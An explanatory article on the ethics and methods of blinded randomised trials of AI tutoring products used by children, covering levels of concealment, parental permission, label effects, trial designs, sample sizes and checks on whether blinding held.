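# Ethics and methodology of blinded AI product trials involving children

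## What is a blinded trial of an AI product, and what can be hidden?

A blinded trial of an AI product compares versions of the product while keeping some of the people involved from knowing which version a participant receives. Suppose two thirteen-year-old classmates use the same homework app to ask about fractions. Both see the same screen and logo, but one company's model answers the first child and a competitor's model answers the second. Neither child knows which model they have. At the end of term, researchers compare the test scores of pupils who had one model with those of pupils who had the other.

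Hiding the model's identity (which AI model, version or company's system produces the answers) can make such a comparison fairer. But it also means that a child doesn't know which system they are using for schoolwork. Under US rules, a thirteen-year-old ordinarily cannot consent to research, and the parents who decide for the child don't know either. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on what the researchers hide and from whom.

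### Randomisation, arms and blinding

In the homework app, each child gets a model at random. This is called randomisation, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, compares its simplest form to a coin toss, though it advises against using an actual coin. If pupils could choose, the keener ones might pick the newer model, and their better scores would then reflect their keenness as much as the model. Random assignment makes the groups, called arms, alike on average before the trial begins, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the model. Researchers can assign individual children, whole classrooms or whole schools. They can also assign single sessions, so that the same child uses both versions.

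Technology companies routinely run comparisons of this kind, called A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and see which does better. An A/B test is a randomised trial, but the users have often agreed only to the terms of service, and the company may never publish the result.

Blinding a trial means withholding information about who receives what from people whom it might influence. If everyone has that information, the trial is open-label. Benjamin Franklin is often credited with the first blinded experiment. He blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, and so showed that it was a sham. Expectations can also affect a trial of a homework app. A pupil who believes she has the better model may try harder or rate it more kindly, which researchers call an expectancy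 effect.

### Four things a trial can hide

Researchers can hide more than a model's name. The table lists four levels of concealment, from least to most, as they would look to a family whose child uses the homework app. Later sections use this scale.

| Step | What the researchers hide | What the family still knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of several disclosed AI models is answering | That there is a trial, which models are in it, and that chance decides between them |
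| 2 | That the trial compares versions | That the child is taking part in a study of the app |
| 3 | Whether an AI or a human is answering | That there is a study, and that the child will get replies |
| 4 | That there is an experiment at all | Only what any user of the app knows |

At step 1 a family gives up fairly little, much like a patient in a drug trial who agrees to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. Parents who distrust one of the two companies can refuse, because they have seen both names. At step 2 they cannot refuse for that reason or ask whether one version might be worse, because nobody has told them that there are two. Step 3 changes what kind of conversation the child thinks they are having. Some children might tell a human tutor things they would never type into a machine, and others the reverse. At step 4 the family has no chance to refuse.

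A trial in British schools illustrates step 3. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching, among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The pupils were using Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When they made a mistake, some received only pre-written hints. For the other 74, a mistake opened a chat session, and the platform decided at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. The screen looked the same in both cases and gave no explicit sign of whether LearnLM was involved. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after sessions with LearnLM, against 60.7% after sessions with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for that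 difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the result only suggests an advantage for LearnLM.

When the pupils agreed to take part, the LearnLM Team told them that their tutors might rely on AI support. That comes close to authorised concealment, which means telling people beforehand that something will be hidden and getting their agreement to that. Other researchers have told participants less. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Türkiye that gave teachers an AI chatbot for a semester, mainly to help them prepare materials. The researchers did not tell the teachers' 2,816 students, in grades 5 to 12, that the teachers were using AI. The AI was behind the teachers' materials rather than a chat window, but the fact withheld from the children was of the same sort. Trials that hide similar facts can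 therefore differ greatly in what the children have agreed to.

A trial at a higher step does not always hide everything that the lower steps hide. For example, an unannounced A/B test on a chatbot belongs at step 4 even if every user knows that a chatbot is answering. A trial that fits several steps belongs at the highest one. At any step, researchers may either leave out a fact (incomplete disclosure) or make people believe something false (deception).

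### Who can be blinded

*CONSORT* lists the people who can bias a medical trial if they know who was assigned to which arm: participants, healthcare providers, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts. The list is slightly different for an AI product for children.

The child is the participant, but researchers will often have to blind the parents too, since a parent who knows which model is answering may well mention it at home, and parents may be filling in questionnaires about the child's progress. Blinding parents is the most awkward case because they also have to decide whether the child takes part. Blinding teachers matters because they can compensate, for instance by giving more help to pupils they believe have the weaker model, but it is sometimes impossible. The tutors in the Eedi trial knew when LearnLM was involved because they were editing its drafts.

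The raters, who mark the essays or score the transcripts, and the analysts, who do the statistics, can also be blinded. So can company staff, who have an interest in the result. If they can see that their own model is losing, they might be tempted to adjust it halfway through or end the trial early. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes the example of a drug trial that kept the treatments secret even from the sponsor's own personnel, except for the staff who handled supplies and designated safety staff. An AI company would need similar exceptions for the engineers who route each child's messages to the right model and for whoever responds when a conversation turns dangerous.

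The term "double blind" is imprecise because many combinations of people can be blinded, and clinicians interpret it and textbooks define it in different ways. It is safer to name the people from whom the researchers hid the arm assignments.

Blinding a rater raises few ethical questions. The rater is an adult doing a job, who knows that the researchers are hiding which arm each child is in and why, and no decision about the rater's own welfare depends on that information. The child need not lose anything either, because researchers can tell every family which model their child has and still keep it from the person marking the essays. Medical researchers routinely blind raters in this way when participants unavoidably know their arm. In *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))*, the plan for a British trial of a course for patients, the outcome assessors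 and the statistician do not know who was assigned to the course. At the start of each follow-up, the researcher asks the patient not to reveal it. Having a rater read children's conversations does raise a privacy question, but it does so whether or not the rater knows the arm.

### Permission, assent, risk and review

US federal regulations supply most of the vocabulary for research with children. Parental permission is a parent's or guardian's agreement to the child taking part. Assent is the child's own affirmative agreement. *§ 46.402 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), does not count a mere failure to object as assent. It defines children as people below the legal age for consenting to the procedures involved, under the law of the place where the research happens.

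Research poses minimal risk when the harm or discomfort expected from it is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* gives the example of drawing a small amount of blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up. For a homework app, it is not obvious whether the right comparison is doing homework without AI or doing it with whatever chatbot the child already uses.

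An ethics committee reviews research on people. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) allows it to approve a study with children only if the study meets additional conditions. Companies can have their own committees. The one that gave a favourable opinion on the Eedi trial is at Google DeepMind, part of the company whose model the trial tested.

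### Why the question is live

Many children already use these products. In a nationally representative 2025 RAND survey cited in Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of US middle and high school students reported using AI for school. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot for ages 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they state an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The product includes Study Mode, which takes a pupil through a problem with guiding questions, and reminders that redirect teenagers to this mode when they seem to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment. AP (2026) reported that the launch came amid alarm among parents, educators and child development experts, who blame chatbots for making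 cheating easier and for suicides.

It is not yet clear whether the new features help teenagers learn. OpenAI mentioned promising gains in its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode and pledged to "measure and publish what we are learning", but did not name a method. One natural choice would be a randomised comparison of two versions of the homework reminder. OpenAI could run it openly or at step 1, 2 or 4 of the scale, but could hardly run it at step 3, because cues in the product consistently identify ChatGPT as an AI. Outside researchers may also run trials. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, describes a $5 million OpenAI grant programme that funds research on teenagers and generative AI and accepts experimental work.

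School systems have gone in opposite directions on generative AI. Accelerate, an organisation that commissions evaluations of classroom tools, noted in September in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) that New York City and Los Angeles had just moved to restrict it in classrooms, while Miami-Dade had given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students.

They have had little good research to go on. In March 2026, Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) warned in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review, that AI tools were developing faster than researchers could evaluate them. The review contained 20 papers with strong causal evidence, none on tools for students in US schools. By the November update, Walker and colleagues counted 52, including 42 on tools that students use, but only five of the new student-facing studies took place in US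 schools. The research also has quality problems. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of 39 studies that pool the results of earlier research on AI in education. All were positive, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

As Walker and colleagues describe them, none of the five American studies compares one AI model with another. The largest randomised study followed 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 who practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Another gave 58 high school students either an interactive AI platform or a static digital textbook. Two more compared an AI reading and writing tool with ordinary English lessons, and the fifth analysed records from a mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Students can see whether an AI tutor is on the screen, so the researchers could hardly have blinded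 them in most of these studies.

When a trial compares two chatbots, researchers can make them look identical on the screen, and they then have to decide whether to tell the children which one they have. Some comparisons between chatbots have already taken place in schools. In Türkiye, about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4, some using a standard version and some using one with teaching guardrails. The standard version raised practice grades but led to a 17% drop on exams taken without the AI, and the guardrails reduced that harm. In Germany, 241 students in grades 7 to 9 used either a standard chatbot or one with added study prompts, and the two groups learned about equally well. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) has since compared AI tutors with one another and with human tutors, using 2,383 participants and questions from the GRE, an admissions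 test for graduate school.

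## Does knowing which AI is answering change the result?

Suppose a school gives half of a year group an older AI model for homework and the other half a newer one, and tells every pupil which they have. At the end of the year, the pupils with the newer model get better exam results. The newer model may have explained fractions more clearly, but an expectancy effect could have produced the same gap, especially if pupils who knew they had the older model made less effort. Randomisation does not rule this out, because the two groups differ both in the model they use and in what they believe about it.

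Blinding keeps beliefs about which AI is answering the same in both groups. Its usefulness depends on how much beliefs about an AI can change the result, and there is very little direct evidence on this for children.

### What an open-label result contains

Write Y(m, l) for the average exam score of pupils who use model m and believe that it is model l. An open-label trial compares Y(new, new) with Y(old, old), and the difference breaks down exactly into three parts:

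Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = model effect + label effect + interaction

The model effect is Y(new, old) − Y(old, old), the change from swapping the model while pupils still believe they have the old one. The label effect is Y(old, new) − Y(old, old), the change from swapping only which model pupils believe they have. The interaction is what remains of the total change, Y(new, new) − Y(old, old), after subtracting both effects. It differs from zero if the label matters more with one model than with the other. For instance, pupils who think they have a powerful model may ask it harder questions, which helps only if the model can answer them.

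Researchers usually give such effects in standard deviations, a measure of the spread of pupils' scores. Suppose the true model effect is 0.10 standard deviations, the label effect is 0.15 and there is no interaction. The open-label trial will show an effect of 0.25. A reader would conclude that the newer model moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, but the model alone moves them only to about the 54th. With an interaction of 0.05, the trial would show 0.30.

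These numbers are invented, but the effects of AI tutors seem small enough that an error of 0.15 standard deviations would be serious. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen students used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Being assigned to that group raised achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A label effect of 0.15 would be about twice that benefit.

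A bigger unblinded trial would not help, because it would only measure the combined effect of the model and its label more precisely. A label can also make a product's results look worse. If pupils distrust the company behind the better model, a label effect of −0.10 could cancel a model effect of 0.10, and the researchers would discard a tutor that works.

In a blinded trial, every pupil believes they have one of two models and doesn't know which, so the label effect drops out of the comparison. If the label and the model don't interact, the trial gives a model effect of 0.10. If they do, it gives the model effect among pupils who are unsure which model they have, which may differ from the effect among pupils who are sure.

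### Separating the model from its name

A blinded trial removes the label effect without measuring it. To measure it, researchers can cross the model with the label, so that each model appears under both names. This is a two-by-two design. With the numbers from the example, and with scores counted from the group that has the old model and knows it, the four groups would look like this:

| | Pupils believe they have the old model | Pupils believe they have the new model |
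|---|---|---|
| Old model answers | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| New model answers | 0.10 | 0.25 |

An open-label trial contains only the top-left and bottom-right groups. With all four groups, researchers can measure the model effect by comparing groups within a column and the label effect by comparing groups within a row. The interaction is the difference in the model effect between the two columns.

The other two groups require telling pupils something untrue. When researchers withhold a label, families know that they are missing a fact and can allow for it, for example by checking the answers more carefully. A pupil given a false label has no such warning, and if she believes she has the stronger model, she may accept mistakes that she would otherwise have questioned. False labels also undermine the parents' decision, because parents who were promised the company they trust agreed to something that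 did not happen if the researchers connected their child to the other one. Afterwards, someone has to explain to the child that an adult at school, or an app the school chose, gave them false information.

Researchers can get part of the same information without lying to anyone. They can randomly assign pupils to the old or new model, and separately randomise whether pupils learn which one they have. The rest know only that they have one of the two. The difference in results between models among pupils who know, minus the same difference among pupils who don't, shows how much the names contribute. This design cannot separate the label's own effect from its interaction with the model.

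The honest design requires many more children. To have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.15 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,400 pupils in the design with false labels and about 5,600 in the honest one, assuming they randomise pupils individually and don't use earlier test scores. The honest design requires four times as many because it relies on a difference between two uncertain differences. A false label is therefore partly a way to save money, which is a weak reason for misleading a child. Researchers who want the full two-by-two design can run it with adults, though the results may not apply to children.

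### Experiments that change only the label

One way to isolate the effect of the label is to keep the tutor the same and change only what students believe about it. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) did this in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* with 27 students aged 18 and 19 on introductory programming courses. Each student had two text chats of about half an hour each, in which they practised explaining in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. The researchers told students that one tutor was human and the other was a new AI, but a single researcher typed all the replies, following a loose script. The team explained the "AI" tutor's slow replies by claiming to have delayed them on purpose, to give students more time to reflect.

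Students liked both tutors. They felt somewhat more connected to the "human" one, with a median score of 19 out of 24 against 16 for the "AI" (p = 0.038), and enjoyed it slightly more, at 11 out of 12 against 10 (p = 0.048). They felt equally competent with both. Because the researchers made four comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold. With 27 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

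The interviews suggest how labeling a tutor as AI or human might affect students. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, although thirteen said the two tutors' feedback felt similar. A human presence made some students work harder and made others anxious about mistakes. One student excused an error by the "AI", saying that AI doesn't remember much, and another excused an error by the "human", saying that humans make mistakes.

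Some students also wrote more casually to the "human" and more explicitly to the "AI". This matters for trials of real chatbots, whose answers depend on what the user types. If a child words a question more carefully because of the name on the screen, the model may give a better answer, so the label could change the teaching as well as the child's opinion of it.

The experiment also shows why the people delivering a trial need blinding. For the first ten students, the tutor knew which part they were playing and worried that this might affect their replies. From the eleventh student on, both sessions used an account called "Tutor", so the tutor could not tell what the student believed. The team then compared the tutor's language before and after the change and found no significant difference in how often it was supportive or informal.

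Vu and colleagues did not test what the students had learned, so they cannot show whether the label affected learning. Some earlier experiments they review come closer to measuring this. In 2009 Lipnevich and Smith gave students detailed feedback on their essays and attributed it to either an instructor or a computer. The attribution made little difference to the students' performance. In a follow-up, however, some students discounted praise from the "computer" because they assumed it was programmed to praise everybody.

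Ratings change more, though not always in the same direction. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that people trusted a feedback provider more, especially its expertise, if they thought it was an AI. But Abendschein and colleagues found that people rated a grader as more competent, trustworthy and well-meaning when it was labeled human. Nazaretsky and colleagues asked students to rate feedback before and after learning its source, and ratings of the AI's feedback fell, above all for genuineness. In studies of supportive messages, people rated identical words as less empathic when they believed an AI had written them, and merely suspecting this made them feel less supported. Koko, an online emotional support service, reported that its users disliked AI-written support once they knew about it.

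Labels don't explain every difference between human and AI feedback. Er and colleagues compared an instructor's feedback with GPT-4's in a Java programming course without telling students which they were getting. The students still found the instructor's feedback more useful and improved their assignments more after receiving it.

As Vu and colleagues describe them, none of these experiments involved schoolchildren or compared one brand of AI with another. Where they give the participants' level of education, it is university. So nobody can yet quantify the label effect for a thirteen-year-old who learns which company's chatbot she has. It seems likely to be smaller than the effect of hearing that a tutor is or isn't human, since the difference between two chatbots is less personal. But it might be large for teenagers who follow AI closely and have a favourite, and close to zero for a nine-year-old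 who has heard of neither company.

### What trials in English schools leave open

Medly is an AI tutoring platform for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on biology, chemistry and physics pupils in Years 9 and 10. For four weeks, a randomly chosen half was meant to spend about 30 minutes a week on Medly. The control group spent the same time revising the same topic with any other resource they liked. At the end, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the control group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48).

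A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the pupils could see whether they were using Medly, so the trial cannot show how much of the 0.33 comes from the tutoring. Medly users may have tried harder because the school had given them something new, while pupils in the control group knew they had missed out. The control group also had to decide for themselves how to revise, whereas Medly set its users an activity each week. Setting weekly activities is arguably part of the product, but the excitement of being chosen is not.

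Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the second, and the loss was also heavier in the control group, at 33.2% against 27.7%. A pupil who knows that he is not getting the new product has less reason to turn up for another test. The Medly group kept about 25 pupils who would probably have left if they had been in the control group. By a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell curve, leaving them out would reduce the effect from 0.33 to about 0.18 if they were the group's highest scorers, or raise it to about 0.48 if they were its lowest. The distortion is probably smaller than in either case, especially as the researchers adjusted for pupils' scores on the first test, but the trial's data cannot show how large it was.

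The marking may also have been biased. An AI marked the answers, and the class teacher then checked them and could change the marks. Four of the six teachers who returned a survey had used Medly in lesson time, so they probably knew which pupils were on it. The trial could not have hidden Medly from the pupils using it, but outside markers who did not know which pupils those were could have removed this risk while raising few ethical concerns.

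Harrison and colleagues call their result preliminary and propose to build up evidence by repeating short trials as the technology changes. Repetition would reduce the influence of chance and of the peculiarities of particular schools, but if every trial is open, it would not remove a label effect, because each trial may contain one.

Two recent Cambridge studies raise the same question about human and AI mathematics tutors. In one, Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the university's Faculty of Education randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at a sixth-form college to a human teacher, an AI tutor or internet search. *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua report on the Chinese site 东方财富网, gives the main results. Students with the teacher solved the most problems. In the second of two rounds, the AI group reported more effort than the teacher group. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group said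 they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group.

The students probably knew which kind of help they had. Ennion (2025), in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, describes the AI as a simplified version of Khanmigo called Tutor Me and mentions no attempt to disguise it. Students could not have mistaken the search engine for a teacher. One of Ennion's aims was to explore how a relationship with a human differs from one with a machine, so it makes sense for students to know which they have, but this knowledge makes the results harder to explain. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the study, suggests that human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that machines may offer a different kind of support. A third possibility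 is that students find it reassuring to know that a person is helping them, whatever that person types.

The other study comes from the university's publishing and exams arm. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) reported on 1 December that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, which would be a fault in the model rather than an effect of its label. Neither summary mentions what the pupils knew about their tutor, so it is unclear whether a label effect also contributed to the result.

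The Eedi trial hid from its pupils whether LearnLM was drafting the tutor's messages. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told the Californian news outlet KION that conversations were longer on average when the AI was involved. The pupils didn't know when it was involved, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference. The tutors did know, and in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* one of them recalls becoming disappointed when a session came without the AI's suggestions. A disappointed tutor may teach less well. Others said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, and if they used these when working alone, they would have narrowed the gap between the arms. The trial had no group of pupils who knew which kind of session they were in, so it cannot show what difference knowing would have made.

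### Ratings, time and tests

Labels are most likely to bias ratings, because the tutor's name is part of what a pupil judges when she rates it. Trust is similarly exposed, as are self-reported effort and stress of the kind Ennion measured. These are the outcomes that changed with the label in the experiments on adults.

Knowing which AI is answering can bias time spent almost as easily. A child who has heard good things about a chatbot may use it for longer, and one who thinks he has the inferior version may give up early. Researchers can record minutes and messages exactly, but that doesn't remove the bias if the label caused the behaviour. Children may also tell a chatbot different things depending on who they think is behind it, which matters for any trial that counts worrying conversations as a measure of safety.

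A test that pupils take later, without the AI, is the least exposed to the label's influence, because believing that you had the better tutor does not teach you to add fractions. The label can still raise the score indirectly if it made the pupil practise more or ask better questions over a term, or if it makes her try harder on the day. Scores on practice problems solved with the AI's help fall somewhere in between, since the label can change how pupils use the help. Lipnevich and Smith's result fits this ordering, but it comes from one experiment on essays, done long before today's chatbots.

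Hiding which model is answering from the children is less useful when a trial relies on a test they take unassisted, graded by markers who don't know which group each child was in. If the main outcome is how much the children like the product or how long they use it, an open-label comparison is very hard to interpret.

### The objection from real-world use

Children usually know whether they are using ChatGPT or Gemini, and they have often heard what their friends and parents think of it. If pupils practise more because they trust the name, the extra practice and whatever they learn from it are real. A school about to buy the product wants to know what will happen when its pupils use it under that name, but a blinded trial does not measure the name's effect.

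This is a good objection to treating only blinded results as worth having, but the two designs estimate different things. A blinded trial estimates the effect of replacing one model with another while beliefs about the model stay the same, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing a model for an app. An open-label trial estimates the combined effect of the model and its reputation, which is closer to what the school wants to know. It is a mistake to confuse the two estimates, as a company does when it presents an open-label difference as proof that its model teaches better.

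Even for the school, an open-label trial is an imperfect guide. Some pupils are disappointed because they know that others got the product they wanted, and this contributes to the difference between the groups. That part of the difference disappears once the school buys the product for everyone. Novelty also wears off, and a company's reputation among teenagers can change within months.

Blinded results also go out of date, because models change quickly. Harrison and colleagues point out that an AI product may have changed materially by the time a trial of it is published. When LearnLM's developers published the Eedi results, for example, Google had already built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini, and the developers advised anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. To apply an old result to a new version, a reader needs to know whether the result came from how the model taught,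 which the new version may share, or from enthusiasm for the model's name.

The objection also has less force for many of the products that children use at school. Pupils using Eedi or Medly see the app's name, not the name of the language model it runs on. If the company compares two models without naming either, the pupils' experience is the same as usual. The objection is strongest when a school is choosing between two well-known chatbots that pupils will use under their own names. In that case, researchers could tell only some of the pupils which chatbot they are using, and so estimate both quantities in the same trial.

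## How is a trial blinded, and how is the blinding checked?

StudentBench, the September 2026 comparison of AI tutors, shows how researchers can blind a chatbot trial, although all its participants were adults. Each participant in Northcutt and colleagues' study took a test of GRE questions, spent an hour in one of several conditions, and then took a second test with new questions on the same skills. Most of the 2,383 participants spent the hour with one of 13 AI tutors, and the researchers did not tell them which model it was.

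Only the comparison among the AI tutors was blind. Participants knew whether their tutor was human, because the human tutors taught by live video and the AI tutors used typed chat. Scores rose by 0.58 percentage points less with AI tutors than with human tutors (90% interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more), and the researchers judged the two equivalent. Participants' beliefs about humans and machines could have shifted that result in either direction.

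### Making the arms look the same

The first step is to put every model behind one interface. All the AI tutors in StudentBench used the same chat window. Within each half of the GRE, they also had the same instructions, which the researchers did not tune for any one model. In a children's homework app, researchers would also have to check how fractions appear on the screen and whether an error message names the company. A neutral name like "Tutor" can replace the brand.

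Reply speed is harder to match. In StudentBench, the typical reply took 1.9 seconds with GPT-5.4 mini and 31 seconds with GPT-5.5 Pro. A child would notice the difference within a few messages. Researchers could delay the faster model's replies, but then every child would wait half a minute for each answer. Northcutt and colleagues also found that students sent more messages to faster tutors. In the mathematics sessions, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the second test. These are only correlations, but they suggest a matched delay could remove part of what makes a fast model useful.

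Whether to match the models' reply times depends on the purpose of the trial. Matching them makes sense when the goal is to find out which model explains fractions better. A company deciding which model to put in its app should probably leave the speeds alone and accept that some children will notice the difference. Choosing models that take about the same time to reply may avoid the problem.

Researchers also need to fix the version of each model for the length of the trial, because an update in one arm would make the comparison harder to interpret and might unblind the children using it. StudentBench used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for mathematics and Sonnet 5 for the verbal questions, so it left Sonnet out of its combined rankings. It also added new models as companies released them. In a school trial, children who enrolled after a model was added might be closer to their exams than those who enrolled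 earlier, so a fair comparison would include only children who enrolled while both models were available.

### Concealing the allocation

Whoever enrols a child must not be able to predict which model the child will get. A teacher who could predict it might delay enrolling a struggling pupil until the better model was next. Software can prevent this by assigning the model only after the family has agreed and the child has been enrolled.

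Blinding is also easier to protect when nobody can predict the next assignment. StudentBench assigned each student at random among the AI tutors that had the fewest students so far. This keeps the groups equal in size, and with 13 tutors the next assignment is hard to predict. With two tutors it would be easy, because if the groups are equal and one child gets model A, the next must get model B. *Effects of fMRI neurofeedback of right inferior frontal cortex*, a trial of brain training for young people with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), avoided this problem by randomising in blocks of varying size. An independent trials unit drew up the assignments. One researcher knew each participant's arm and delivered the treatment from a shielded computer, but had no contact with the families afterwards and could not share the information with colleagues.

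In an AI trial, a server can do that researcher's job. The server needs a list that matches each child's code to a model, and only a few engineers should be able to open that list.

The analysts receive data in which the arms are labelled A and B. They write their code and decide whom to exclude before anyone tells them which is which. This stops them from choosing the analysis that favours their preferred model, but exclusions can still bias the result. Northcutt and colleagues dropped 186 sessions because the student had used the AI tutor too little. None of their exclusion rules used scores on the second test, but a dull or slow tutor may cause students to disengage, and dropping those students would make the tutor look better than it is. The main analysis of a children's trial should keep every child in the arm to which the researchers assigned them.

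### Sessions, children or classes

Whether researchers randomise sessions, children or whole classes affects how many children they need and how easily the blinding fails.

The Eedi trial randomised sessions, so the same pupil could get LearnLM's drafts one day and not the next. Comparing each child's results across sessions removes much of the variation between children. However, what a child learns from one model carries over to her later sessions with the other. Randomising sessions therefore works for outcomes that researchers can measure straight away, such as the answer to the next question, but not for an end-of-term exam. A child who uses both models is also more likely to notice a change.

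If each child keeps one model all term, researchers can attribute the exam result to it. But classmates who compare answers to the same question and find them very different will realize that they have different models. They may also share the better explanation, which reduces the difference in results between the arms.

Giving a whole class the same model makes pupils less likely to see a classmate using a different one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a similar design with 211 undergraduates. They ran two computer labs at a time, allowed AI in one and forbade it in the other, and put dividers between the screens. They told the students which condition they were in, so the trial was not blind, but students without AI could not watch a neighbour using it. Randomising by class also creates a risk to blinding, because one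 pupil who discovers the model's name can tell everyone else who has it.

The usual rule for the number of children in each of two arms is

n ≈ 16/d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The 16 comes from the uncertainty in comparing two averages. With n children per arm, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n). The true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four trials in five get there. Setting d = 2.8√(2/n) gives n = 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d².

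For d = 0.2, researchers need 400 children per arm. For d = 0.1 they need 1,600, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

Randomising classes requires more children, because pupils who share a teacher tend to get similar results. Researchers multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and ρ = 0.15, the multiplier is 4.6. If each child instead uses both models, the total is about 16(1 − r)/d², where r is the correlation between children's results with the two models. The table assumes r = 0.5 and no carry-over.

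| What researchers randomise | Carry-over between models | Talk between classmates | Children in total, d = 0.2 | Children in total, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Serious | Each child can also compare the models herself | 200 | 800 |
| Children | None | Serious | 800 | 3,200 |
| Classes | None | Mostly between classes | 3,680 | 14,720 |

Adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce these figures. If earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, a trial that randomises children needs about half as many.

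The rule also shows the limits of StudentBench. Each AI tutor had between 71 and 97 students in each half of the GRE it covered, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points, between two tutors. Across both halves, AI tutoring beat watching unrelated videos by only 6.15 points. StudentBench could therefore miss a difference between two AI tutors as large as the whole benefit of AI tutoring.

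### How blinding fails

Models write differently even when their interfaces look identical. Northcutt and colleagues scored transcripts for six teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Models from the same company had similar scores, and the companies' ranges did not overlap. Those scores are averages over many conversations, so it is much harder to identify the company from a single chat. Still, a teenager who uses one of these chatbots every day might recognise it. Researchers could use a program to rewrite every answer in a standard style, but the trial would then test the rewritten answers instead of the ones the product normally gives.

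A child may also ask the tutor what it is. Researchers should ask each model this before the trial, in as many wordings as they can think of, because a single reply naming the model's maker would end the blinding. They can instruct every model to reply that it is an AI tutor and that the study is keeping its name hidden until the end. This reply is true and fits what families agreed to at step 1. The same reasoning does not justify instructing a model to deny being an AI, because that would deceive the child.

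Blinding can fail when parents recognise a product they use at work or find the company's name in a privacy notice. It can also fail when siblings compare tablets, but researchers can reduce that risk by putting siblings in the same arm.

A poor alternative can also reveal to children which group they are in. The protocol *Cognitive computer training in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* explains why its researchers rejected a placebo version of their program. A version with no training effect would have had to be somewhat boring, so children might have used it less and guessed their group. The same could happen in a trial that compares a good AI tutor with a deliberately weak one.

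Sometimes families cannot avoid knowing which arm their child is in. In *A serious game for children with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder*, parents received an email naming their child's group, and the researchers could not guarantee that they would still be blind themselves ten weeks later. Researchers can also hide what the study is looking for. In *Social visual attention as a treatment outcome*, autistic teenagers and their parents knew who had a computer game, but the researchers never told them that it trained attention to eye gaze. This may stop participants from adjusting their behavior to what is being tested, but it does not reduce their excitement about having the game.

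### Asking people to guess

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking people which arm they think each participant was in. In the neurofeedback trial, participants, carers and researchers were asked this at the end of treatment. The blinding had worked for the participants and their parents, but not for the researchers.

Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, turns the answers into a number for each arm:

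index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers

Suppose 100 children used the newer model. If 45 guess right, 25 guess wrong and 30 say "don't know", the index is (45 − 25)/100 = 0.20. Random guessing would give 0, while 1 means everyone guessed correctly and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly. The 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. Because the interval excludes 0, some children had probably worked out which model they had, or at least leaned towards the right answer.

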